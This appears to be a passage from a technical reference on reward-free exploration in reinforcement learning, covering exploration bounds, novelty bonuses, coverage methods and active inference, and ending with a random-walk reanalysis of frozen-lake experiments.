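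Ridel and Cohen (2026) showed in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no method can improve on this result by more than logarithmic factors. They let the agent wait in the initial state and made the transitions change from step to step, so the agent must learn the hard states of Jin and colleagues afresh for on the order of $H$ steps. The table gives the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, for transitions that may change from step to step and rewards of at most 1 per step.

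| Result | Rewards served | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | all | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | all | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ménard and colleagues | all | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ridel and Cohen, lower bound | all | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhang, Ma and Singla | small finite class | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ridel and Cohen | small finite class | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

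The last result matches the known minimum for a single reward. An earlier method had the same leading term, but its second term was $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$. With the lake's numbers, that second term is larger than the leading one unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 1 in 157 million. Ridel and Cohen reduced the second term to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, which is smaller than the leading term once $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 135. When $\varepsilon$ is larger than that, their method still needs more exploration than anyone has proved necessary.

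All these bounds describe the worst environment of a given size. For the lake with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ gives about 109 million episodes, although an agent that knew the ice was not slippery could learn the whole layout from 24 different moves. The lake's transitions also stay the same throughout an episode. For that case, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) proves a bound that grows only with the logarithm of $H$, with error measured as a share of the largest possible total reward, so longer episodes make exploration hardly any harder.

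### Surprise instead of counts

Counting fails when the agent almost never sees the same state twice, as with camera images. Many designers then use prediction error instead. The agent trains a network to predict its next observation and receives a bonus equal to the error, which is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network learns. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a simpler target. One network has fixed random weights, a second learns to imitate its output for each observation, and the bonus is the difference between their outputs.

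An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks out anything it cannot predict, even if there is nothing to learn. Suppose cell 7 contains a screen that shows a new random digit from 0 to 9 after every move. The best prediction is always 4.5, and its average squared error is 8.25 however long the agent trains. The error falls to zero on the rest of the lake, so the agent ends up in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Lidayan and colleagues' television had no value for a Bayes-optimal agent because its information led to no reward, but an agent rewarded for surprise has no such way to judge whether information is useful.

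One remedy is to train several models on different samples of the agent's data and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus. The predictions tend to differ in places the agent hasn't visited, because no data from there constrains them. In front of the screen of random digits, the models all come to predict the average, 4.5. If each has seen its own 100 digits, the variance between their predictions is about 0.08, and it keeps falling as they see more. The bonus therefore fades once more data would no longer change the models, even though the digits remain unpredictable.

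*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose their own target states and try to reach them. Some choose targets on which several value estimates disagree. This method has a weakness when a target is impossible to reach, because the disagreement persists until every estimate reflects enough failures, and each failed attempt uses up an episode without bringing new data.

Other remedies change what the agent tries to predict:

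- It can predict only those features of an observation that help it guess which action it has just taken. A random digit doesn't help, so the features leave it out. This fails if one of the agent's actions changes the channel.
- It can earn a bonus for the fall in its error instead of the error itself, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The error at the screen stays at 8.25 on average, so the bonus there is about zero. But the agent needs many observations to tell slow progress from chance.
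- With random network distillation, the target depends only on the digit on the screen, so the second network can learn all ten and the bonus disappears. If the screen shows fresh static every time, each image is new and some bonus may remain.

Visit counts also fail when the agent observes static, for the same reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in spaces as large as those of images, nearly every observation is unique, so counts are almost equal everywhere and the agent can no longer use them to identify what is new.

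### Policies that keep covering the space

A bonus that fades can leave the agent with good data but a poor policy. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how prediction-error bonuses make agents keep returning to regions they have already explored. The agent visits a region until it can predict it, then moves on. Later, its network partly forgets the first region, so the bonus there rises and the agent goes back. At any given moment, the policy may visit only a small part of the space.

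This does no harm if somebody can attach a new reward to the stored moves. But sometimes the agent finds out about the reward only by arriving at the right place, and then it needs a policy that still goes everywhere. ROVER, the method of Pratticò and colleagues, aims for such a policy. It measures coverage through the occupancy $d^\pi(s)$, the probability of finding the agent in state $s$ if one stops it after a random number of steps. In a problem small enough for a table, ROVER minimises

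$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)^2$$

which is the probability of finding the agent in the same state on two independent occasions. The sum is 1 for an agent that never leaves cell 1, and would be 1/8 for one that spread its time evenly over the eight reachable cells. In larger problems, ROVER learns which states resemble each other and also penalises time spent in similar ones.

ROVER estimates occupancy with a learned model. Where the model has no data, it predicts almost no occupancy, which wrongly looks like perfect coverage. Pratticò and colleagues assign the missing occupancy to an imaginary "sink" state, with a penalty that the designer sets. In a deliberately harsh test, where the model learned only from the latest batch of data, the agent without a sink kept moving back and forth between the first few rooms. With the sink, it expanded into new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

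In a chain of five rooms and in a maze, ROVER visited every cell with far fewer samples than five other reward-free methods. Once trained, its policy could cover the space again with about a tenth of the samples it first needed. However, the environments have only four actions, and the team built them to expose the failures that ROVER corrects, so the results are little evidence of how ROVER would perform with robots or video games.

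SUN, the method of Yang and colleagues, scores each possible target $g$ by

$$\frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of earlier visits to the target. $V(s,g)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ the number of steps needed to get there, so it is 0 for a place that the agent cannot reach. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent in cell 1 has visited cell 2 a hundred times and cell 6 five times. Cell 2 scores 0.9/100 = 0.009 and cell 6 scores 0.729/5 = 0.146, so the agent sets out for cell 6. It drops the target if the estimated value falls below what it was at the start, a sign that something has gone wrong.

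Yang and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the space that the agent had visited at least once, and evenness as the entropy of its visits, scaled from 0 to 1. They averaged both over the whole of training, with 20 random seeds, in grid worlds, mazes and simulated control tasks:

| Method | Coverage | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
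| Random moves | 0.402 | 0.705 |

AdaGoal and DISCOVER choose targets by disagreement. The experiments used AdaGoal's neural-network version, which lacks the distance limit of the original tabular version and tended to pick targets that were too far away. In the grid worlds, all methods eventually visited everything, so they differed only in how evenly they did so. SUN can propose only targets it has already seen, and it ignores what it might discover on the way.

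An agent can score high on evenness and still miss part of its world. If it divides its time equally among eight of nine reachable cells and never enters the ninth, its evenness is 0.946, but it will be unprepared if the reward turns up in the ninth. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) notes that most methods fix one measure of coverage in advance, usually entropy or a similar quantity. Ridel and Cohen start from a stricter measure, the sum of the logarithms of the visiting probabilities, which falls without limit as any single probability approaches zero. Jin and colleagues derived the best known guarantee for exploring by entropy, which grows with $S^5$, but they don't rule out a better one.

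### Whether a bonus is just another reward

One could object that none of these agents works without reward. UCBZero adds up numbers and chooses the actions with the highest expected total, as any reinforcement learning agent does, and Jin and colleagues call the numbers they invent rewards. Under the reward hypothesis, such an agent has the goal of going where it has rarely been.

These algorithms are correctly described as "reward-free" in the sense that the agent receives no information about the later task while it explores. More precisely, Ridel and Cohen state that the agent never observes the environment's rewards, and that its own reward in each episode depends only on data from earlier episodes. An agent could compute its own reward in this way even if every reward in the environment were zero, or if nobody had decided what those rewards would be.

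The bonus also differs from the rewards in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which depend only on the latest observation and action. The bonus for bumping into the left-hand wall is large the first time and tiny the thousandth time, even though the agent sees and does the same thing. The theorem would cover the bonus only if the agent's observations included its counts. We also judge an explorer by how good its policies are once a real reward arrives, not by how much bonus it has collected.

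The objection does hold for claims about what agents do "by themselves" without reward. A Q-learning agent with a count bonus explores because a designer added a term to its update. The designer also decides what counts as new. If the agent counts cells, the bonus for visiting the screen in cell 7 soon shrinks. If it counts combinations of cell and digit, cell 7 counts as ten different places, and the agent spends far more time there.

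## How does an agent act on preferences over observations instead of rewards?

Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, scores information and preferences together, whereas an agent with an exploration bonus gathers information because its designer has added a term for it to the reward. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, start from the fact that living things survive only while their sensations stay within a certain range. An active inference agent has a model that assigns such sensations a high probability in advance, and it acts to bring them about. A designer gives the agent a goal by making some observations more probable than others in a preference distribution.

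The agent forms beliefs about its present situation by minimising its variational free energy, and it chooses actions by minimising a different quantity, its expected free energy.

### A model of the lake

The agent treats the state of the world as hidden and infers it from observations, much as a person infers the temperature of a stove from the warmth they feel. In the lake model of Sajid and colleagues, the hidden state consists of the agent's cell, which is one of nine, and the Frisbee's location, which is one of two, so there are 18 possible states. After each move, the agent observes its cell and a score that is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere.

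The agent's generative model describes how states follow one another and how they produce observations. The literature labels its parts, and the preferences, with letters:

| Part | Contents on the lake |
|---|---|
| D: beliefs about the start | the agent is in cell 1, and the Frisbee is equally likely to be in cell 6 or cell 8 |
| B: transitions | where each move leads; the agent cannot leave cells 6 and 8 or move the Frisbee |
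| A: observations | which cell and score the agent observes in each state |
| C: preferences | how strongly it prefers each score |

A "belief" here is just a probability distribution. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the rule for updating it after action $a_{t-1}$ and observation $o_t$:

$$q(s_t) \propto p(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, q(s_{t-1})$$

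The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the observation. While the agent crosses plain ice, it observes only neutral scores, which are equally likely wherever the Frisbee is, so it still gives each location a probability of one half. After a single score from cell 6 or cell 8, the agent knows where the Frisbee is. Sajid and colleagues' agent carries this knowledge into the next episode.

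In large models the exact calculation takes too long. The agent then searches for an approximate belief $q(s)$ with a low variational free energy:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln (q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise of the observation, which doesn't depend on $q$, so $F$ is lowest when $q$ is the correct posterior. For example, suppose the score is wrong 2% of the time and the agent sees a positive score in cell 6. Its free energy is 1.97 if it still considers both locations equally likely, and reaches the minimum, 0.69, if it gives cell 6 a probability of 98%.

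### Expected free energy

To choose an action, the agent scores whole sequences of future actions, or plans. For one future step, the expected free energy of plan $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln p_C(o)\big]$$

Here $q(s \mid \pi)$ is the state that the agent predicts under the plan, $q(s \mid o,\pi)$ is what it would believe after observing $o$, and $p_C$ is the preference distribution. Grouping the first two terms gives

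$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}}$$

Information gain is the average amount by which the observation would change the agent's beliefs. Preference satisfaction is high when the plan probably leads to preferred observations. Both terms are subtracted in $G$, so a plan with a low $G$ is informative, likely to lead to preferred observations, or both.

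The other standard form follows from Bayes' rule, by which $q(s \mid \pi)/q(s \mid o,\pi)$ equals $q(o \mid \pi)/p(o \mid s)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\, H\big[p(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Risk is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

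This form has no separate term for information gain, but still includes it. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and that risk contains this entropy with a minus sign. Reading either risk or ambiguity alone is therefore misleading. For example, the screen of random digits in cell 7 adds $\ln 10$, or 2.30, to the ambiguity of being there. But if the agent has no preference among digits, the screen also lowers the risk by 2.30, because the agent predicts all ten digits equally often, which matches its flat preferences. The two changes cancel, so the screen neither attracts nor repels the agent.

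The agent then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-G(\pi)/\beta}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-G(\pi')/\beta}}$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how random the choice is. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent draws a plan from this distribution, carries out only its first action, and then draws again.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard formula for expected free energy, $G$, can be derived as the average of $F$ over future observations only with an additional approximation. According to Sajid and colleagues, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) proposes a different formula without the ambiguity term, and its agents do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want to describe curious agents. An active inference agent's curiosity therefore comes partly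 from the choice of formula, as it does for an agent given an exploration bonus.

### Preferences of four nats

Sajid and colleagues gave the positive score a log preference of +4 nats and the negative score −4. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so each additional nat multiplies a probability by $e$, about 2.72. The 8-nat difference makes the Frisbee $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as probable as the hole under the preference distribution. If the neutral score has a log preference of 0, the probabilities are 98.2% for the Frisbee, 1.8% for plain ice and 0.03% for the hole.

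The table gives $G$ for plans of three moves, counting only the final observation. It leaves out a constant for the agent's position, which is the same for every plan.

| Where the plan ends | Information gain | $G$ with preferences of ±4 | $G$ with flat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain ice | 0 | 4.02 | 1.10 |
| cell 6 or 8, Frisbee's location unknown | 0.69 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| the Frisbee, location known | 0 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
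| the hole, location known | 0 | 8.02 | 1.10 |

Once the agent knows where the Frisbee is, it is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to draw a given plan that ends there as one that ends on plain ice. Of the 64 possible three-move plans, three lead to the Frisbee and three to the hole. If the temperature is 1 and the agent follows the plan it draws, it fetches the Frisbee about 74% of the time. A lower temperature would bring this close to 100%.

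Before the agent knows where the Frisbee and the hole are, its preferences give it no reason to leave the plain ice. Each is equally likely to be in cell 6 or cell 8, so +4 and −4 average to 0, the value of a neutral score. These cells are attractive only because of the information gain.

### Flat preferences

With flat preferences, each of the three scores has a probability of one third. Preference satisfaction is then $-\ln 3$ for every plan, so only information gain can separate them. A visit to cell 6 changes the agent's belief about the Frisbee from one half to certainty, whichever score it finds there. The gain is therefore

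$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1/2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

Cell 8 yields the same amount, because finding the hole reveals the Frisbee's location just as well as finding the Frisbee. With a temperature of 1 and the gain counted once, a plan that reaches either cell is $e^{\ln 2} = 2$ times as probable as one that reaches neither.

Six of the 64 plans of three moves reach cell 6 or cell 8, so an agent that picks a plan at random gets there 9% of the time. Doubling the weight of those six plans raises this to only 17%. At a temperature of 0.5 they get four times the weight instead of twice, and an agent that always takes a plan with the lowest $G$ gets there every time. So how curious the agent looks depends heavily on how it turns scores into actions.

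If the agent could use one move to ask where the Frisbee is, it would gain the same 0.69 nats two moves sooner. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent without reward, it therefore has a reason to ask, even though it has no use for the answer.

After one visit, the agent knows the Frisbee's location. If it is also certain about the rest of its model, no observation can change its beliefs, so every plan has an information gain of zero and a $G$ of 1.10. All plans are then equally probable, and the agent wanders aimlessly, like a Q-learning agent that breaks ties at random. The agent would regain some curiosity if it thought the Frisbee might move between episodes. With a 5% chance of a move, another visit would yield about 0.20 nats of information, and a plan that gets there would be 1.22 times as probable as one that does not.

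It also matters whether preferences are flat over observations or over states. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) computes risk from predicted states instead of predicted observations. If such an agent prefers all 18 states equally, going to cell 6 loses its 0.69-nat advantage over staying on plain ice, because the agent predicts even odds for the Frisbee's location in both cases and neither plan involves any ambiguity. The agent would now avoid the screen of random digits, because nothing offsets the screen's ambiguity.

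### Counting the same information again

Most programs calculate $G$ separately for each future step and add up the results, rather than counting the gain once. van Oostrum and colleagues show that this sum comes from treating the steps as independent, whereas the original formula scores all future states and observations jointly. In the joint formula, a plan that visits cell 6 gains $\ln 2$ in total, however early it arrives and however long it stays.

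In the step-by-step sum, the agent predicts its belief at each step from what it knows now, as if it had observed nothing in between. Suppose a plan has five moves and reaches cell 6 on the third. The agent cannot leave the cell, so it would see the same score after the third, fourth and fifth moves. The sum adds $\ln 2$ each time because the agent compares the score with its original belief of one half.

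| Arrival at cell 6 or 8 | Times counted | Probability relative to a plan that never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| third move | 3 | 8 |
| fourth move | 2 | 4 |
| fifth move | 1 | 2 |

The sum therefore favours early arrival, although the agent learns the same thing in every row. For plans of 15 moves, arriving on the third would count 13 times and make the plan $2^{13}$, or 8,192, times as probable as one that never arrives. Sajid and colleagues' program discards any plan that is at most 1/128 as probable as the best one. Since 128 is $2^7$, it would discard a plan that falls seven counts behind when preferences are flat.

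An example from van Oostrum and colleagues shows the effect. An agent starts in the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. Of the 16 possible two-move plans, staying in the centre both times has a probability of 0.022, going to the cue and back to the centre has 0.046, and going to the cue and staying there has 0.091, the highest. Each step at the cue roughly doubles the probability, though the second gives the agent no new information. In practice this does little harm, because the agent plans again after its first move. By then the cue has shown it where the reward is, so the gain is zero and the most probable plan is to go to the reward.

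The sum has another limitation, which is that a fixed sequence of actions cannot depend on what the agent observes along the way. The sensible plan in this maze, however, is to look at the cue and then enter the arm it indicates. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares an agent that uses this sum with one that plans as though it could never learn from later observations. Both predict the future in the same way, but the first agent's information-gain term partly makes up for this flaw in planning, because it leads the agent to look at the cue anyway.

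*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) replaces the fixed sequences with a search over future beliefs. The agent imagines each possible observation, updates its belief as if it had seen it, and only then considers the next action. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes this as searching a tree of belief states. On the lake, the imagined belief is already certain after the first score from cell 6, so later scores add nothing. The drawback is that the tree branches with every possible observation as well as every action, so the method examines only sufficiently probable paths.

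### Uncertain states and uncertain rules

The Frisbee's location is part of the hidden state. An agent can also be uncertain about its model's parameters, such as the probability that a move succeeds on slippery ice. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits the information gain into one part for states and one for parameters. For parameters $\theta$, the term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta \mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta)\big]$$

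Researchers usually use "novelty" to mean the information a plan is expected to give about the model's parameters. They subtract it from $G$, so a plan scores better if it teaches the agent how the world works. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that such plans maximise the mutual information between observations and parameters. If the agent can see the whole state, it has no hidden states to learn about, so *Scaling active inference* (2019) leaves out the term for information about hidden states.

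A move becomes less novel as the agent gains experience with it. If the agent starts with a Beta(1,1) prior on the chance that a move succeeds, trying the move once yields an expected 0.193 nats of information. After 8 successes and 2 slips, another try yields an expected 0.039 nats, and after 80 successes and 20 slips only 0.005. An agent with flat preferences still has a reason to try unfamiliar moves after it has located the Frisbee, until it knows them well. In their main comparison, Sajid and colleagues started the agent with counts of 100 for what it knew about the lake, which leaves very little novelty.

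*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* tests the two kinds of information gain separately. A simulated rat chooses between a maze arm with a small, guaranteed reward and one with a large reward of unknown probability. One version of the agent values novelty but ignores ambiguity, another avoids ambiguity but ignores novelty, and a third explores only through random choices. Each version played 100 experiments of 32 trials.

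When the large reward appeared 85% of the time, the novelty-seeking agent soon learned to prefer the risky arm. The ambiguity-avoiding agent kept choosing the safe arm, because it had no hidden state to learn about and the risky arm's outcome was uncertain. The ambiguity-avoiding agent did better when the chance of a large reward changed at random from trial to trial and a cue revealed the current chance. It consulted the cue every time and chose correctly, while the novelty-seeking agent learned nothing in one trial that helped in the next. When the chance stayed the same and the cue was available, both did better than the agent that explored at random.

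An uncertain outcome can thus attract or repel an agent, depending on where the uncertainty comes from. In the same paper, an agent facing a true chance of 50% tried the risky arm for about ten trials and then switched to the safe one. The outcome was as unpredictable as before, but the agent had nothing more to learn about the odds.

### How designers set preferences

The simplest way to specify preferences is to assign each observation a number and convert the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Only the differences between the numbers matter, since adding the same amount to each leaves the probabilities unchanged. Van Oostrum and colleagues give reward, no reward and loss probabilities in the ratio 3:2:1, so their agent considers reward only three times as probable as loss, a far milder preference than the 2,981 to 1 on the lake.

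A designer who already has a reward function can convert it into preferences. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes the preference distribution $p_C$ as proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the reward. Whether such preferences are just rewards under another name is disputed. For continuous measurements, a designer can use a bell curve centred on the desired value. The agent in *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark resembling the video game Pong, has such a preference over only the observation channel that registers collisions. It simulates the observations that each candidate plan would produce and chooses the plan with the lowest $G$.

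The size of the numbers matters as well as their order, because the agent adds them to its information gain. Wei makes this explicit by multiplying the rewards by a factor $\lambda$ before converting them. The agent then behaves as if it maximised

$$\text{reward} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{information gain}$$

Suppose cell 7 reliably gives an observation that the agent prefers to plain ice by 0.5 nats, and the Frisbee's location is unknown. If the agent scores plans only by their final observations, it chooses to visit cell 6, because the information gain there is 0.69 nats. If the designer doubles all the preferences, cell 7 is worth 1 nat and the agent goes there instead, whereas doubling every reward would not change a reinforcement learner's goal. Wei warns that information can distract an agent from its task if its preferences are weak, and advises designers to make preferences strong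 enough to outweigh information gain.

### Four ways to set one goal

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the form of the preferences matters when the goal stays the same. Their agents start in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid without obstacles and must reach the bottom right corner. They see which cell they are in but must learn where each move leads. Each episode has five time steps, including the start, so an agent makes four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal, each with two moves right and two down.

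The agents' preferences were over states. They were either hard, with nearly all the probability on a single cell, or soft, with the probability spread according to distance from the target. Some agents also received intermediate goals that marked out a route, with a separate preference distribution for each step. Torresan and colleagues trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Agents that reached the goal |
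|---|---|---|
| hard | yes | all of them in every episode from the eighth on |
| soft | yes | slower to learn, and fewer than all in several episodes even after the 17th |
| soft | no | a sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| hard | no | a smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |

Torresan and colleagues also report that the agents without intermediate goals reached the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent can be at the goal only on the last of the five steps, so the maximum is 20%, and the figures correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, this small difference is weak evidence that soft preferences are better.

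The failures without intermediate goals occur because a vague prediction can be closer to the agent's preferences than a precise one. Risk measures how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. For example, suppose the preference distribution gives the goal 92% and each of the other eight cells 1%. Being certain of standing in a particular wrong cell has a risk of 4.61, while having no idea which of the nine cells it will be in has a risk of only 1.91. A familiar plan that solves the task takes the agent through three wrong cells before the goal, for a total risk of about 13.9. An untried plan with completely unknown outcomes totals about 7.6 over the same four steps, so it looks better to the agent.

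Intermediate hard goals remove the problem because the right plan then matches the preferences at every step, so its total falls to about 0.3. Soft preferences reduce the problem. Agents without either remedy still often succeeded, because they added up the probabilities of all plans that began with the same action and took the action with the highest sum, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six correct plans usually had a higher combined probability than the misleading ones.

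The mistake also adds to the exploration that the novelty term encourages, because the risk term makes unfamiliar plans look good and the agent tries them. Agents with intermediate goals settled on one route and learned less about where other moves lead. Agents without them made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if an obstacle blocked one of the routes, but did not test this.

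## What happened when the three kinds of agent were run without reward?

When Sajid and colleagues set every reward on the lake to zero, their Q-learning agents never reached the Frisbee. Their Bayesian agents reached it in 40% of episodes, and their active inference agents, with flat preferences, in 44%. Sajid and colleagues concluded that the two belief-based agents keep exploring without reward. But an agent that moved at random would have reached the Frisbee in 39% of episodes, and the paper doesn't include that baseline.

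Sajid, Ball, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston posted the paper in 2019 and published a revised version in 2021. It compares the agents in two experiments, one mostly about how well they learn and one that varies the rewards.

### The agents with a reward

| Agent | What it knows at the start | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | nothing about the lake | learning rate 0.5, discount factor 0.99, ε either fixed at 0.1 or falling from 1 to 0 |
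| Bayesian | where moves probably lead, and that the Frisbee is in cell 6 or 8 | Beta priors with counts of 1, discount factor 0.9 |
| Active inference | the same | counts of 100, log preferences of +4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole |
| Active inference, flat | the same | counts of 100, log preference of 0 for every outcome |

The Q-learning agent therefore had to discover facts that the designers had given to the others. In the first experiment, each agent played 500 episodes, and Sajid and colleagues repeated this 200 times. The Frisbee either stayed in cell 6 or changed places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. The average scores were:

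| Agent | Frisbee stays in cell 6 | Frisbee and hole change places |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, ε falling to 0 | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, flat | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The active inference agent recovered from each switch after one failed episode. Five such failures, plus an average of half a failure for the initial guess, add up to 5.5 in 500 episodes, which gives a score of exactly 98.90. The reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover from the first switch. The Bayesian agent took longer to recover each time because it had accumulated more counts for the old location.

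This difference comes mainly from the agents' models. After a single fall into the hole, the active inference agent can infer where the Frisbee is, whereas the Bayesian agent averages its old and new experience into one estimate of the reward. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs about the current location turned a learning problem into an inference problem. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent could also recover quickly if it used the same two-location model.

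### The agents without a reward

In the second experiment, 100 agents of each kind played 100 episodes each, with the Frisbee always in cell 6. Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and plain ice. For active inference they converted the rewards into preferences, so that a reward of −100 became a log preference of −ln 5. Each entry below gives the average score, with the average number of moves in brackets. An episode that reaches the time limit counts as 15 moves.

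| Frisbee | Hole | Plain ice | Q-learning | Bayesian | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 (15.00) | 39.94 (9.17) | 44.00 (8.67) |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.56 (3.53) | 99.77 (3.02) | 99.52 (3.03) |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 96.00 (3.48) | 99.89 (3.00) | 99.47 (3.00) |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 96.47 (3.42) | 99.79 (3.01) | 99.58 (3.00) |
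| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.32 (3.58) | 99.74 (3.00) | 99.50 (3.07) |

When the Frisbee has a reward, all three agents nearly always fetch it, and the Bayesian and active inference agents behave almost identically. The first row is harder to interpret because a score of 40 could come from deliberate exploration or from aimless walking.

### What a random walk would score

The following baseline, and the checks that use it, are this reference's own calculations. Suppose an agent chooses left, right, up or down with equal probability at every step. The lake is symmetrical about the diagonal through cells 1, 5 and 9, so cells 2 and 4 can share one state of a Markov chain, and cells 3 and 7 another. The rules of the lake then give these probabilities for one move:

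| From | To 1 | To 2 or 4 | To 3 or 7 | To 5 | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities that the agent is in cell 1, in cell 2 or 4, in cell 3 or 7, and in cell 5. After one more move they become

$$a'=\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac{b}{4},\quad b'=\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac{b}{4}+\tfrac{c}{4}+\tfrac{d}{2},\quad c'=\tfrac{b}{4}+\tfrac{c}{2},\quad d'=\tfrac{b}{4}$$

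and the probability that the episode ends on that move is $c/4+d/2$. Starting from $a=1$ and repeating the calculation 15 times gives:

| Moves | Cell 1 | Cell 2 or 4 | Cell 3 or 7 | Cell 5 | Episode over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 28.1% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 17.0% | 25.2% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 35.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 15.3% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 60.4% |
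| 15 | 5.3% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 78.8% |

By symmetry, half of the episodes that end do so at the Frisbee, so the random walker scores 39.4. The average number of moves is 9.20, which is the sum of the probabilities that the walk is still going after 0, 1, 2, ..., 14 moves.

### The Bayesian agent matches the random walk

The Bayesian agent's average score was 39.94, and its average number of moves was 9.17. If 10,000 episodes are independent, chance typically shifts a random walker's average score by about 0.5 and its average number of moves by about 0.04. Both of the Bayesian agent's averages are within about those amounts of the baseline, so they are not evidence of directed exploration.

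They do not rule it out either. An agent that went straight to cell 6 or cell 8 in its first episode, to find out what was there, and then moved at random in the other 99 would average 39.5 and 9.14. These figures fit the Bayesian agent's results just as well. The agents' first moves would be more informative than their averages, because half of a random walker's first moves hit a wall.

In the revised version, Sajid and colleagues suggest that scores between 40 and 45 reflect a kind of information gain, in which agents explore to improve their model of the world. But in both versions they also explain the scores by saying that the agents' beliefs about which moves bring preferred outcomes stay uniform. An agent with such beliefs has no reason to favour any move, so if it breaks ties at random, it behaves like the random walker, without any drive to learn.

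### Why Q-learning scored zero

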